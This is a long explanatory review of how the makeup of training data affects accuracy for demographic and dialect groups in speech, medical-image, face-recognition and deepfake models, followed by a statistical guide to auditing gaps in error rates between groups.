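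Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, note that researchers often reuse established speech datasets because new recordings require participants, privacy safeguards and quality checks. Gaps in older datasets therefore persist, and a choice that made sense for one project, such as recruiting students for Switchboard-2, can affect systems built decades later.

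The makeup of a medical dataset depends on which hospitals and studies contribute to it. Chen and colleagues' intensive-care notes all came from Boston, and the study that supplied many of Rolf and colleagues' skin images contributed only images of benign lesions. Adding a clinic changes the mix of diagnoses and equipment as well as patients, so it can be hard to tell which change affected the model.

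Text datasets have a similar problem. Longpre and colleagues examined those used in the later stages of training, when developers teach a language model to follow instructions. Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied over a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Text generated by other AI models was the fastest-growing source and had reached about a tenth of that amount by 2024. Wikipedia's editors write in formal, standard language, so its text contains little dialect even before filtering. A filter that treats dialect spelling or grammar as a sign of low quality would remove some of it.

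Filters can also remove speakers from audio collections. Volunteers have rejected 12% of the English clips in Common Voice. Some of those recordings are no doubt faulty, but a reviewer may also reject a correct reading in an unfamiliar accent. Mozilla asks reviewers to allow for accents but doesn't take their own backgrounds into account, so its published figures can't show how often this happens. Researchers then filter the clips further. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, started with 98,579 English speakers from Common Voice and kept only those with at least two clips and a usable age, gender and accent. They needed the labels to study how voice models encode these traits. The requirements removed almost nine in ten speakers, and of the 11,209 left, 80% were men and 51% had US accents.

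### Missing labels and unpublished data

Most speech datasets are too poorly documented for anyone to make even a rough table like the one for Common Voice. *Right the docs* (2023) compared the documentation of nine well-known voice datasets. Two described the speakers' accents, one described their ages, and none described variation in dialect or vocabulary. In Common Voice's Pashto collection, 98% of speakers gave no gender, and *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) concludes that nobody can use it to check for gender bias. Standard language codes don't help much with dialects either. Lau and colleagues point out that African American English and Scottish English don't have their own codes.

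Even when a dataset labels speakers' accents, some of the labels may be guesses. For *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), a linguist standardised the speakers' own descriptions, changing "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English", for example. Some speakers had described their accent only as "fluent", so the linguist assigned them a local accent based on where they had lived and which languages they spoke. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* stresses that the labels are not definitive, because accent is a matter of identity as well as sound. Requiring more personal details would make datasets easier to check, but Markl warns that it could drive contributors away or lead them to give false answers.

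Companies' own data are even harder to examine. Agnew and colleagues found 77 proprietary datasets in the papers they reviewed, and the developers had not released 61 of them, often without giving a reason. Reid and Williams asked ten commercial suppliers of voice data how they recorded accents. Three replied, and none was comfortable being quoted directly. They said accent labels followed the client's specification and usually named a country or region. Public audits may therefore overstate the gaps in commercial systems if companies have privately recorded the missing speakers, or understate them if companies have mainly collected more speech from groups that are already well represented. Developers' published tests rarely resolve this uncertainty, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations examined in *Connecting the Dots* addressed varied accents at all.

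Even a fully labelled dataset wouldn't show how well a model trained on it works. Markl cites an earlier study in which DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open speech recogniser, did worse for speakers of African American English after training on Common Voice. The documentation didn't mention the dialect, so nobody could have predicted this from it. But a group with a small share of the data doesn't always have a high error rate, as the results for Hispanic patients in the Boston hospital data showed. Likewise, whether 267 Scottish readers are enough for a recogniser may depend on whether it can learn most of what it needs from other speakers of English.

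## Experiments that change the mix of training data

Training a speech recogniser on different mixes of voices can show whether it needs more Scottish ones, which a count of the Scottish voices in its dataset cannot show. Many researchers keep the total number of examples fixed, so each example they add from one group replaces an example from another, and any lasting change in accuracy comes from the mix. Others add examples without removing any. That is closer to what a developer with a recording budget would do, but it changes the total as well as each group's share.

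### Eleven mixes of the same data

Alloula and colleagues ran fixed-total experiments on four datasets. The tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, online comments as toxic or acceptable, and coloured handwritten digits as odd or even. They first trained each model on a random sample of its dataset. They then split other examples into two groups, such as women and men, and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on smaller sets drawn from those groups. For each pair of groups, they made eleven sets, raising one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each mix nine times.

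To measure how much the mix mattered, they fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share rose. A slope of 0.05 means that the model is about five percentage points more accurate for a group when that group supplies all the fine-tuning data than when it supplies none. The slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14. These are some of the averages over the two groups in a pair, from runs in which fine-tuning could adjust the whole model:

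| Dataset | How the examples were split | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 0.129 |
| Skin lesions | Patient's sex | 0.058 |
| Skin lesions | Patient's age (under or over 50) | 0.049 |
| Skin lesions | At random | −0.010 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 0.094 |
| Comments | Mentions race or not | 0.037 |
| Comments | At random | 0.008 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 0.034 |
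| Chest X-rays | Patient's sex | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | Patient's race (white or not) | −0.003 |
| Chest X-rays | At random | 0.000 |

A random split contains no real groups, so its slope roughly shows how much the results vary by chance. By that standard, patients' sex and race made little or no difference to the X-ray model, but the view from which the X-ray was taken did matter. The result for race covers only a split into white and non-white patients, and Alloula and colleagues point out that a finer grouping might have given a different answer.

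These slopes probably understate the effect of leaving a group out altogether, because the starting model had already learned from a sample that included every group. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch on the different mixes, the pattern was similar but the effects were much larger than when they retrained only the final layer. A straight line also understates the effect at the extremes, because the models' error changed about twice as fast when a group's share was near 0 or 100% as it did over the whole range.

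Alloula and colleagues tested three common expectations about when extra data helps a group most, and none held across the X-rays, skin lesions and comments. Developers often expect the largest benefit when a group was rare in the original training data, when the model started out inaccurate for that group, or when one answer is much more common than the other within it. Rarity had no significant correlation with the benefit in any of the three datasets. Low starting accuracy went with a larger benefit in the X-rays and the comments, and the mix of answers was strongly correlated with the benefit in the comments.

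### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose another explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation, and its final layer computes the answer from that list. According to the hypothesis, a group's share of the training data matters more when its representations are further from those of other groups. Suppose an X-ray model gives women with fluid around the lungs nearly the same representations as men with fluid, and healthy women nearly the same as healthy men. A final layer that has learned to tell which men have fluid will then work for women too, so adding more women changes little. If the two groups' representations are far apart, the final layer needs examples from both.

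Alloula and colleagues split the handwritten digits by colour (red or green) and by value (low or high). Each group had the same share of the original data, the same starting accuracy and the same proportion of even numbers, so the three usual expectations gave no reason to predict a difference between the two splits. The model's task was to sort odd digits from even ones, which requires recognising the digit but not its colour. Its representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. Accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply when fine-tuning left them out, while accuracy on red or green digits hardly changed.

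They also prove a theorem for a restricted case. It assumes a yes-or-no task and two models that share the same fixed representation. Only the final layers differ, because they learned from datasets that differ only in the groups' shares. Both models face the same test population, and accuracy gives equal weight to cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no. The distance between the groups, ε, is the largest difference in how often their representations fall in any one region, comparing only examples with the same right answer. It is 0 if the groups look identical to the final layer and 1 if they never overlap. Then, for either group:

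change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

When two groups have nearly the same representations, any rule for the final layer must work nearly as well for one group as for everyone. In both the model trained on the old mix and the one trained on the new mix, each group's accuracy can differ from overall accuracy by at most ε, so the change in a group's accuracy can differ from the change in overall accuracy by at most 2ε. If ε is 0.03 and the new mix changes overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, neither group's accuracy can change by more than 6.2 points.

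The theorem only sets an upper limit on the effect of the mix, so it guarantees that the mix matters little when the groups are close together, but not that it matters when they are far apart. The evidence that it matters when they are far apart is a correlation, which Alloula and colleagues found in all three real datasets and in two large X-ray models built by other teams. In those two models, balancing the data by X-ray view or scanner type raised accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

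Measuring ε is difficult. Alloula and colleagues estimated the distance separately for each number in the representation and averaged the results. This average can be smaller than the distance in the theorem, which covers all the numbers together. Small samples, however, inflate the estimate. In the skin data, even random groups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart, so the theorem allowed changes of over 50 percentage points and ruled out almost nothing.

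Alloula and colleagues tested whether separation causes the sensitivity by training an X-ray model with a penalty for representing different views differently. The measured separation fell by about 13% and the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty may have removed information that the model needed. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

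### Skin lesions and tissue slides

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, looked more closely at sex and age. They trained a standard image model on seven sets of skin images, ranging from all male to all female. Each set had the same number of images, split equally between malignant and benign lesions. They measured how well the model trained on each set ranked malignant lesions above benign ones in a test set with equal numbers of men and women.

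When men supplied 75% or more of the images, the model did better for men. When women supplied 75% or 95%, it did about equally well for both, and it did better for women only when the training set had no men. A model can apparently learn enough about men's lesions from a few men, or from women, but not enough about women's lesions from a few women or from men. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the model relies on features such as body hair, but they did not test this.

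The results for age were different. Raumanns and colleagues used three training sets: one with mostly younger patients, one with mostly older patients and one balanced. The model did best for patients aged 50 or under with all three. Older skin has more wrinkles and pigment changes, which may hide the signs of cancer. If so, the gap comes from the difficulty of the task rather than from missing data. However, the mostly older set had only 2,348 training images, about half as many as the mostly younger set, so it was not a fair test of how much adding older patients would help. They also ran each mix only five times and did no significance tests.

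Raumanns and colleagues also contrast their results for sex with an earlier study of a commercial skin-cancer classifier. That classifier showed no significant difference between the sexes, although its more than 150,000 training images were mostly of men. They think the amount of data may explain this. Alloula and colleagues saw a weaker version of the same effect in their X-rays, where a smaller fine-tuning set made accuracy slightly more sensitive to the mix.

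Both studies show that the mix of patients in the training data can affect a skin model. But neither varied skin tone, so they do not show how much of any racial gap in diagnosis comes from a lack of images of dark skin.

A study of tissue slides bears on whether models represent groups differently in the first place. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) used 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients in New York. They trained models to predict each patient's sex, age group and self-reported race from the slides, rather than to diagnose disease. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average scores across organs were 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. Race was easiest to predict from skin, at 0.79, while predictions from the pancreas were close to guessing, at 0.53.

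Balancing the groups during training barely changed these scores, lowering them by 0.006 for sex, 0.007 for age and 0.018 for race. This is less surprising given that an existing model had already turned the slides into representations, and Chen, Verma and colleagues balanced only the training of a smaller model that took them as input. Their result shows that those representations contained information about the groups, which the smaller model could extract with or without balanced data. Some of this information may come from differences in diagnosis or from how the hospital handled the samples, whereas the latent separation hypothesis concerns only patients with the same diagnosis. When Chen, Verma and colleagues trained on groups of cases with similar diagnoses, the score for race from skin was still 0.73. Whether a cancer model built on these representations would be sensitive to the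 mix of patients remains to be tested.

### Race in face recognition

For faces, researchers have varied race directly. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained models to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Their data came with four labels: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They first trained on one group at a time, with 7,000 people in each. One widely used method, ArcFace, got the following percentages of pairs right, where guessing would give about 50%:

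| Training faces | African test faces | Asian test faces | Caucasian test faces | Indian test faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

The results for African and Caucasian faces fit the missing-data explanation. A model trained only on Caucasian faces scored 14 percentage points lower on African faces than one trained only on African faces. But models trained on African or Caucasian faces, with no Asian faces, scored higher on Asian faces than a model trained on Asian faces. Gwilliam and colleagues got this same result for Asian faces with the other three methods they tried.

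The framing of the photographs may be part of the reason. Asian and Indian faces fill more of the picture in the training data than in the test data, and Gwilliam and colleagues think this could have affected the scores. If so, a developer who added more Asian faces from the same source would also be adding more photographs that are framed more tightly than those in the test data.

The researchers then trained ArcFace on 89 mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. With equal numbers from the four groups, it scored 80.7% on Caucasian faces and 71.7% on African and Asian ones, a gap of nine points. When the African share rose to 30% and the others fell to about 23% each, the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed to 7.6 points, with the same average accuracy. But a mix with 28% African faces left the gap at about nine points, so some of these differences are likely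 to be chance, and the exact percentage probably means little.

In another experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues added 12,500 photographs from one group, either as five more of each person already in the dataset or as ten each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of the same people helped more in all but one comparison, contrary to the usual expectation that new people add more information. Repeated pictures may have helped because a face recogniser has to learn how much one person's appearance can vary between photographs. Adding Caucasian photographs this way improved accuracy on African faces almost as much as on Caucasian ones.

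Equal head counts may also hide an imbalance within a group. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, had a program score how strongly each face showed the traits of its labelled group. Removing people with high scores from the training data lowered accuracy for their group much faster than removing people with low scores. Neto and colleagues then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring person from whichever group had the lowest average. Models trained on the remaining data were more accurate than models trained on sets of similar size with equal head counts, and their accuracy differed less between groups. One worry is that this method treats people with low scores as dispensable. A test that reports only one average for each of the same four group labels may not reveal whether the model gets worse for them.

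Balancing training data by sex has also failed to close the gap in accuracy between men and women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes an experiment in which Albiero and colleagues trained networks from scratch with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of photographs of each. Gwilliam and colleagues cite Albiero's work as showing that the gap remained.

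### Deepfake detectors

Deepfake detectors decide whether a video of a person is real or generated. *Fair Talking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four detectors after training each on a balanced and an unbalanced set of videos. Both sets contained 4,743 videos, so a difference in size could not explain the results, and both had the same proportion of real and fake videos. Balanced training made all four detectors more accurate overall.

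Balancing the training data had a less consistent effect on the gap between groups. Wu and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served of eight groups, defined by sex and race. Balancing reduced this gap from 3.5 to 1.2 percentage points for one detector and from 1.8 to 0.6 for another, but left it unchanged for a third and raised it from 3.1 to 3.4 for the fourth. The margins of error for balanced and unbalanced training overlapped for every detector. Most of their other measures of unfairness improved.

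They repeated the comparison with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos in each training set. In the unbalanced set, about 65% of the people were men, 40% were white and 11% were Black. This time, balancing reduced the accuracy gap for all four detectors. For the detector whose gap had not changed before, it fell from 3.9 to 1.5 points. This again suggests that the mix matters more when data are scarce, although one pair of experiments is weak evidence.

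In the main experiments, the real and fake videos showed different people. When Wu and colleagues tested the four detectors on real and fake videos of the same people, none did much better than guessing, and some did worse. The detectors may have been relying on differences between the people rather than signs of forgery. If so, balancing the data may have changed how well that shortcut worked for each group, and the results would be weak evidence of how balancing affects a detector that recognises forgeries.

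### Jamaican Patois

Jamaican Patois, also called Jamaican Creole, is related to English but has its own grammar and vocabulary. Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, collected 5,110 half-minute clips of Jamaican songs, about 42.6 hours in all, and transcribed them by hand. They used the clips to fine-tune four sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which had already trained on 680,000 hours of audio in many languages. The best word error rates were:

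| Hours of Patois music | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Base | Whisper Small | Whisper Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79% | 69% | 51% | 40% |
| 35 | 73% | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| 40 | 70% | 58% | 41% | 30% |

Whisper Large, which is bigger than any of these models, had a WER of 89% on the same kind of music without fine-tuning, compared with about 5% on standard English. Forty hours of suitable recordings therefore improved transcription of these songs far more than a larger model and hundreds of thousands of hours of other speech did. *The Greek podcast corpus* (2024) reports a similar result for Greek, where smaller Whisper models outperformed an untuned large one after fine-tuning on 60 hours of podcasts with machine-made transcripts.

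The fall from 89% to 30% reflects more than the addition of Patois to the training data. The fine-tuned models also learned to pick out singing over instruments and to use Madden and colleagues' spelling of Patois, which differs from the standard English spelling that Whisper mostly learned. A model fine-tuned on 40 hours of songs in standard English would have helped to separate these effects, but the experiment did not include one. Madden and colleagues also did not report whether fine-tuning made the models worse at other kinds of English. The result is encouraging for a bank that wants to understand Jamaican callers, but the 30% figure comes from songs and may not apply to telephone calls.

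Madden and colleagues fitted a simple scaling law to the twelve fine-tuned results:

WER = 158.06 · M^(−0.255) · D^(−0.269)

M is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the hours of Patois music. Doubling the data multiplies the WER by 2^(−0.269), or about 0.83, whatever the starting point. For Whisper Medium, going from 40 hours to 80 should lower the WER from 30% to about 25%, and 160 hours should lower it to about 21%. Halving the WER from 30% would take about 13 times as much data, or more than 500 hours. Doubling the size of the model has nearly the same effect, multiplying the WER by 2^(−0.255), or about 0.84.

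The law averages over differences between the models. When the data doubled from 20 hours to 40, the WER fell by 25% for Whisper Medium but only 11% for Whisper Tiny. The fit also rests on just three amounts of data, all between 20 and 40 hours, and the formula has no floor, so it implies that enough recordings would remove every error. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, reports that the model's accuracy on English improved rapidly between 3,000 and 13,000 hours of training data and then much more slowly up to 54,000 hours. These limits make the law's estimate for 500 hours of Patois little more than a guess, though its estimate for 80 hours is reasonable.

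### When adding a group's data helps, does nothing or harms

Together, these experiments suggest that more data from a group helps most when the model needs to learn something about that group that it can't learn from other people's data, and has few examples to learn it from. Patois meets both conditions, as do African faces in a model trained only on Caucasian ones. Patients' sex in chest X-rays does not meet the first, at least for detecting fluid, and the commercial skin classifier trained on 150,000 images may not meet the second. This agrees with the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues, in which the benefit of a group's own examples shrinks as they accumulate.

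When accuracy for a group stays flat as its share of the training data rises, the model may already have learned what it needs from other people's data, and the group may be doing well. Alternatively, the group may have reached its error floor, in which case its error rate may be high and adding more of its data won't lower it. Developers can only tell these cases apart by looking at the group's error rate as well as the slope.

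Changing the mix of training data is most likely to cause harm when the total number of examples is fixed. Replacing men's skin images with women's lowered the model's performance for men once no images of men were left. Adding the women's images without removing the men's might have avoided this. Increasing a group's share can also harm that same group if the new examples are less useful than the ones they replace. This happened with Asian faces in the single-group experiments. Alloula and colleagues cite other cases from medical imaging, in which accuracy on images of women sometimes fell as women's share of the training data rose. Adding examples without removing any is safer, but it can still cause harm, as it did in the skin study that contributed only benign lesions.

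For accents and dialects, the latent separation hypothesis gives some reason to expect that representation matters, because a speech recogniser has to process a caller's pronunciation, whereas a digit model can work without using colour. But Alloula and colleagues tested only yes-or-no tasks, and the Patois and Greek experiments added data without keeping the total fixed. A closer test would train one recogniser on ordinary conversation, vary the share of African American English while keeping the number of hours and speakers the same, and measure the WER for every group at each share.

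## How a gap between groups is measured

An auditor can measure how a finished system's errors differ between groups without seeing its training data. The procedure is much the same for a speech recogniser, a face search or a voice check. The auditor should make the main decisions, including the choice of groups and thresholds, before looking at any results, because trying several options afterwards makes it easy to find or miss a gap by chance.

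### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the imaginary bank's voice check locks out genuine customers who speak African American English more often than those who speak Mainstream US English. The auditor should first define the groups by the trait that might cause the errors, which here is dialect rather than race.

Next, the auditor gathers test recordings that the developers did not use for training. The speakers should resemble the bank's customers, and both groups should call over the same kinds of telephone line.

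The auditor then chooses a measure, here the false negative rate, and should apply the bank's threshold to both groups. If the auditor instead set a separate threshold for each group so that both had a false negative rate of 10%, that gap would disappear, but a gap in false positives might replace it. With a speech recogniser, the auditor also has to decide how to average the word error rate (WER). Pooling all of a group's words gives long recordings more weight, while averaging the WER of each recording gives a two-word reply the same weight as a long story.

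Finally, the auditor runs the test, computes each group's error rate and calculates a confidence interval for the difference. Suppose 1,800 customers from each group call once, and the system rejects 180 speakers of Mainstream US English and 234 speakers of African American English. The false negative rates are 10% and 13%, a gap of three percentage points.

### How many trials it takes

Another 3,600 customers would give a slightly different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one such test to another:

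SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p is a group's error rate and n is its number of independent trials. With these figures, the standard error is about 1.06 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from 0.9 to 5.1 points. If the auditor repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the measured gap, but the true gap could be one point or five.

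The auditor can also work out beforehand how many trials to run:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the expected size. For rates of 10% and 13%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,800 trials per group. Distinguishing 10% from 11.5% would take nearly four times as many. Comparing rare errors also takes many trials. In face searches, distinguishing a false positive identification rate of 0.4% from one of 0.8% takes about 5,800 searches per group.

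The confidence interval should be for the difference between the groups. With 1,500 customers per group, the separate intervals for 10% and 13% would overlap, but the interval for the difference would exclude zero.

### Why auditors should resample speakers

These formulas assume that each trial is independent. If the auditor had instead recorded 36 calls from each of 50 people per group, each group would still have 1,800 calls, but a person whose voice the system handles badly would be rejected repeatedly. If the correlation between the results of two calls by the same person is 0.1, the 1,800 calls carry as much information as 1,800 / (1 + 35 × 0.1) = 400 independent ones, and the interval for the same three-point gap runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points. However many calls those 50 people made, the calls would carry no more information than 500 independent ones.

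Words are even less independent than calls, because an error on one word can cause an error on the next. Auditors therefore often use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) explains how to do this when recordings come in related blocks, such as all the recordings of one speaker. To apply the method to a gap between groups, an auditor with 50 speakers per group would draw 50 speakers from each group at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the recordings of every speaker drawn. The auditor would then compute both groups' WERs and subtract one from the other. After 1,000 rounds, the 25th and 975th gaps in order of size are the ends of the 95% interval.

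Liu and Peng tested the method on the difference between two recognisers rather than two groups. In a simulation with blocks of 30 strongly related recordings, resampling single recordings produced "95%" intervals that contained the true difference 41% of the time. Resampling whole blocks raised this to 96%. On two real datasets, the intervals from resampling blocks were about 1.5 and 2 times as wide as those from resampling single recordings.

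A confidence interval that is too narrow can make a chance difference look like bias. In *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) simulated two groups with identical true error rates, each with 5,000 recordings from 100 speakers. When speakers varied a good deal, the usual method produced a significant gap in 43% of runs instead of the expected 5%. They also tested a recogniser on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. By the usual method, men had a significantly lower WER than women in one test set and a significantly higher one in the other. The sets had only 40 and 33 speakers, and neither gap was significant once the analysis allowed for differences between speakers.

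Their alternative to the bootstrap is a regression:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other factors

The speaker effect accounts for some people being harder to recognise than others, so the group effect has to be distinguishable from that variation. Yet auditors still resample individual recordings rather than speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) used this method to calculate its confidence intervals by ethnicity and accent, which are probably too narrow if the same people contributed several recordings.

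### Recordings from different places

Even a precisely measured gap may be attributed to the wrong cause if the groups' recordings differ in some other way. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, found an example in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues and Mojarad and Tang used. Researchers recorded the interviews in several American towns and cities between 1966 and 2019, some on tape and some digitally. Whisper's WER was 56% for speakers from Princeville, North Carolina, and about half that for speakers from two places in Georgia. Koenecke and colleagues had attributed high error rates in Princeville to its speakers' heavier use of dialect features, but the Princeville interviews were also recorded on tape.

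Li and colleagues then ran Whisper on 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville in a documentary with professional sound. The word error rate was 29%. They call the problem confounding by provenance, meaning that a recording's source affects both its sound quality and the dialect in it, so an auditor can mistake one effect for the other.

The film is suggestive but not conclusive. Its makers may have chosen people who spoke clearly, and people may speak more carefully on camera. The language in Princeville also seems distinctive. When Li and colleagues trained small language models on transcripts from each of the other places, the Princeville transcripts were the hardest for most of the models to predict. Equipment and dialect probably both contributed to the 56%.

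The results on the film also showed that testing a model on recordings from the same source as its training data can miss a drop in accuracy on other speech. Fine-tuning Whisper on CORAAL lowered its average WER on other CORAAL recordings from 34% to 27%, but its WER on the film rose to 82%.

If an auditor has measured the confounding factor, regression can help separate its effect from that of group membership. Liu, Veliche and Peng simulated two equally well-recognised groups and a factor, such as noise, that raised errors by 11%. When the factor affected 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's, the usual method reported a false gap in 83% of runs. Including the factor in the regression reduced this to 5%. But if all of one group's recordings were on tape and all of the other's were digital, no regression could determine whether a gap came from the group or the recording format.

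Whether to adjust the measured gap depends on what the auditor wants to know. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the compression used on telephone lines degrades women's voices more than men's. An auditor should include that effect when measuring how often the bank's system fails female customers, but separate it out when assessing whether the bank needs more recordings of women.

### Transcripts that count dialect as error

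WER also depends on how the human transcript treats dialect grammar, as in the call about the bank card. CORAAL's transcribers wrote dialect grammar as they heard it but generally used standard spelling for dialect pronunciation. Adding a missing "is" therefore counts as an insertion error, which may account for some of the extra errors that Mojarad and Tang found where speakers left out "is" or "are". The added "is" did no harm in the bank call, but in a court record it would change what the witness said.

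*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL, one by linguists and three by professional transcribers. Scoring one human transcript against another gave WERs of about 10 to 20%, and a recogniser's WER could change by 5% depending on which transcript it was scored against. The most common classifiable differences were in fillers, false starts and repetitions, followed by dialect grammar. In its style guide, one company told transcribers to follow "English grammar conventions" and also to preserve what the speaker said, but these instructions conflict when the speaker's dialect has different grammar.

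A gap of a few points between dialects could therefore come partly from the transcribers. One remedy is to accept several correct answers, as in the format *asr_eval* (2026) describes, where annotators list acceptable alternatives. *mu-bench* (2026) instead uses a language model to rewrite the recogniser's output in the style of the human transcript before scoring. This saves work but, as *mu-bench* acknowledges, it can hide real errors.

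### Text cleaning, subgroups and invented words

In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn against three common shortcuts: cleaning the text in only one way, comparing only broad groups, and reporting only WER. They tested six commercial recognisers on interviews with 321 people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and 216 people without it. In a standard audit, the WER was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. The same shortcuts can mislead an audit of dialects, although these figures measure a gap for aphasia, not dialect, and describe the products as they were in October 2023.

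Before computing WER, auditors usually clean both transcripts, for instance by removing "um". Mei and colleagues compared five levels of cleaning, from none to removing fillers, word fragments and repeated words and phrases. The average WER for speakers with aphasia varied by no more than two points, but the ranking of the products changed. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's recogniser with little cleaning and significantly worse with the most. All six people with aphasia who gave a preference chose the most heavily cleaned text because it best reflected what they had meant to say. Speakers of a dialect might not want their grammar cleaned in the same way, so an auditor would have to ask them.

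The broad comparison also hid large differences among people with aphasia. Across the six products, WER averaged 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent forms and 21% for those with non-fluent forms. It was 31% for the most severe type, though only 12 participants had it. The category "Black speakers" can be just as broad, since it includes people from both Rochester and Princeville.

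Splitting groups further leaves fewer speakers in each subgroup, which widens the confidence intervals. It also adds comparisons, which makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 64%. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing the subgroups in advance and using a stricter standard of significance, as Mei and colleagues did.

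Because WER counts all errors equally, it is also a poor measure of invented text. Mei and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a speaker described a viral illness and Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". In their own test, they checked a subset of Whisper's transcripts by hand and found 56 with invented text, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. They found no invented text from the other five products. Long silences made inventions more likely, so a group that pauses more may get more of them even if its WER looks acceptable. Auditors can separately report the share of recordings with invented text.

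### Real recordings and synthetic voices

Researchers can avoid differences in equipment and wording by generating the test speech. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) had a speech synthesiser read 120 texts in 24 voices and ten styles, such as cheerful or whispered, producing 28,800 recordings. The voices covered two genders, three age bands and four accents. Because the speech was synthetic and every voice read the same texts in the same styles, differences in microphone or wording could not explain a gap between accents.

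One study tested whether a gap was larger than chance would produce by shuffling whole voices between the groups 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled groups differed by at least as much as the real ones. Shuffling whole voices allows for recordings in the same voice being related. The method is limited because the 28,800 recordings contain only six voices per accent.

Synthetic speech lacks much of what makes real calls difficult. The texts are fixed, so this test could not detect problems with dialect grammar, and a synthesiser may exaggerate or soften an accent. Shamsaie and Modarressi also regenerated the 3.1% of recordings that a recogniser transcribed with a word error rate above 5%. This removes faulty audio but may also remove accented speech that recognisers often get wrong, which would make the measured gap too small.

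Ten speech models ranked in nearly the same order on the synthetic test as on 60 hours of real conversation, with a correlation of 0.93. The gaps for particular groups had a correlation of 0.86 between the two tests. This is encouraging, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the gaps were the same size, and all the synthetic voices came from one synthesiser. An auditor can use synthetic voices to check whether accent alone changes a result, and real recordings to estimate how large the gap is for customers.

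### When the groups are unknown

Companies often don't know which dialect their customers speak, but they can search for the speakers their system serves badly. At Amazon, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, first identified groups of speakers with poor recognition and then aimed remedies at them. An auditor can group speakers by region or by how alike their voices sound. The groups need checking on fresh recordings, because the worst of many groups will look bad partly by chance. A group's poor results may also reflect noisy phones rather than an accent.

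A program can also guess each speaker's group. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* used a dialect classifier to pick out likely African American English and measure the gap. The classifier's mistakes change the result. Suppose the true WERs are 30% for the dialect and 15% for everyone else. If 20% of the recordings labeled as dialect are actually other speech, and 5% of the remaining recordings are actually dialect, the measured WERs will be 27% and about 15.8%, a gap of about 11 points instead of 15.

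That calculation assumes the classifier's mistakes are random. If the classifier recognises only speakers with many dialect features, and those speakers are also the hardest to transcribe, the measured gap will be larger than the true gap for all the dialect's speakers. Auditors can estimate the mistakes by labelling a sample by hand, but human labels are uncertain too. When Mojarad and Tang had two people judge whether speakers had dropped the last consonant of words such as "test", the two agreed only 60% of the time.

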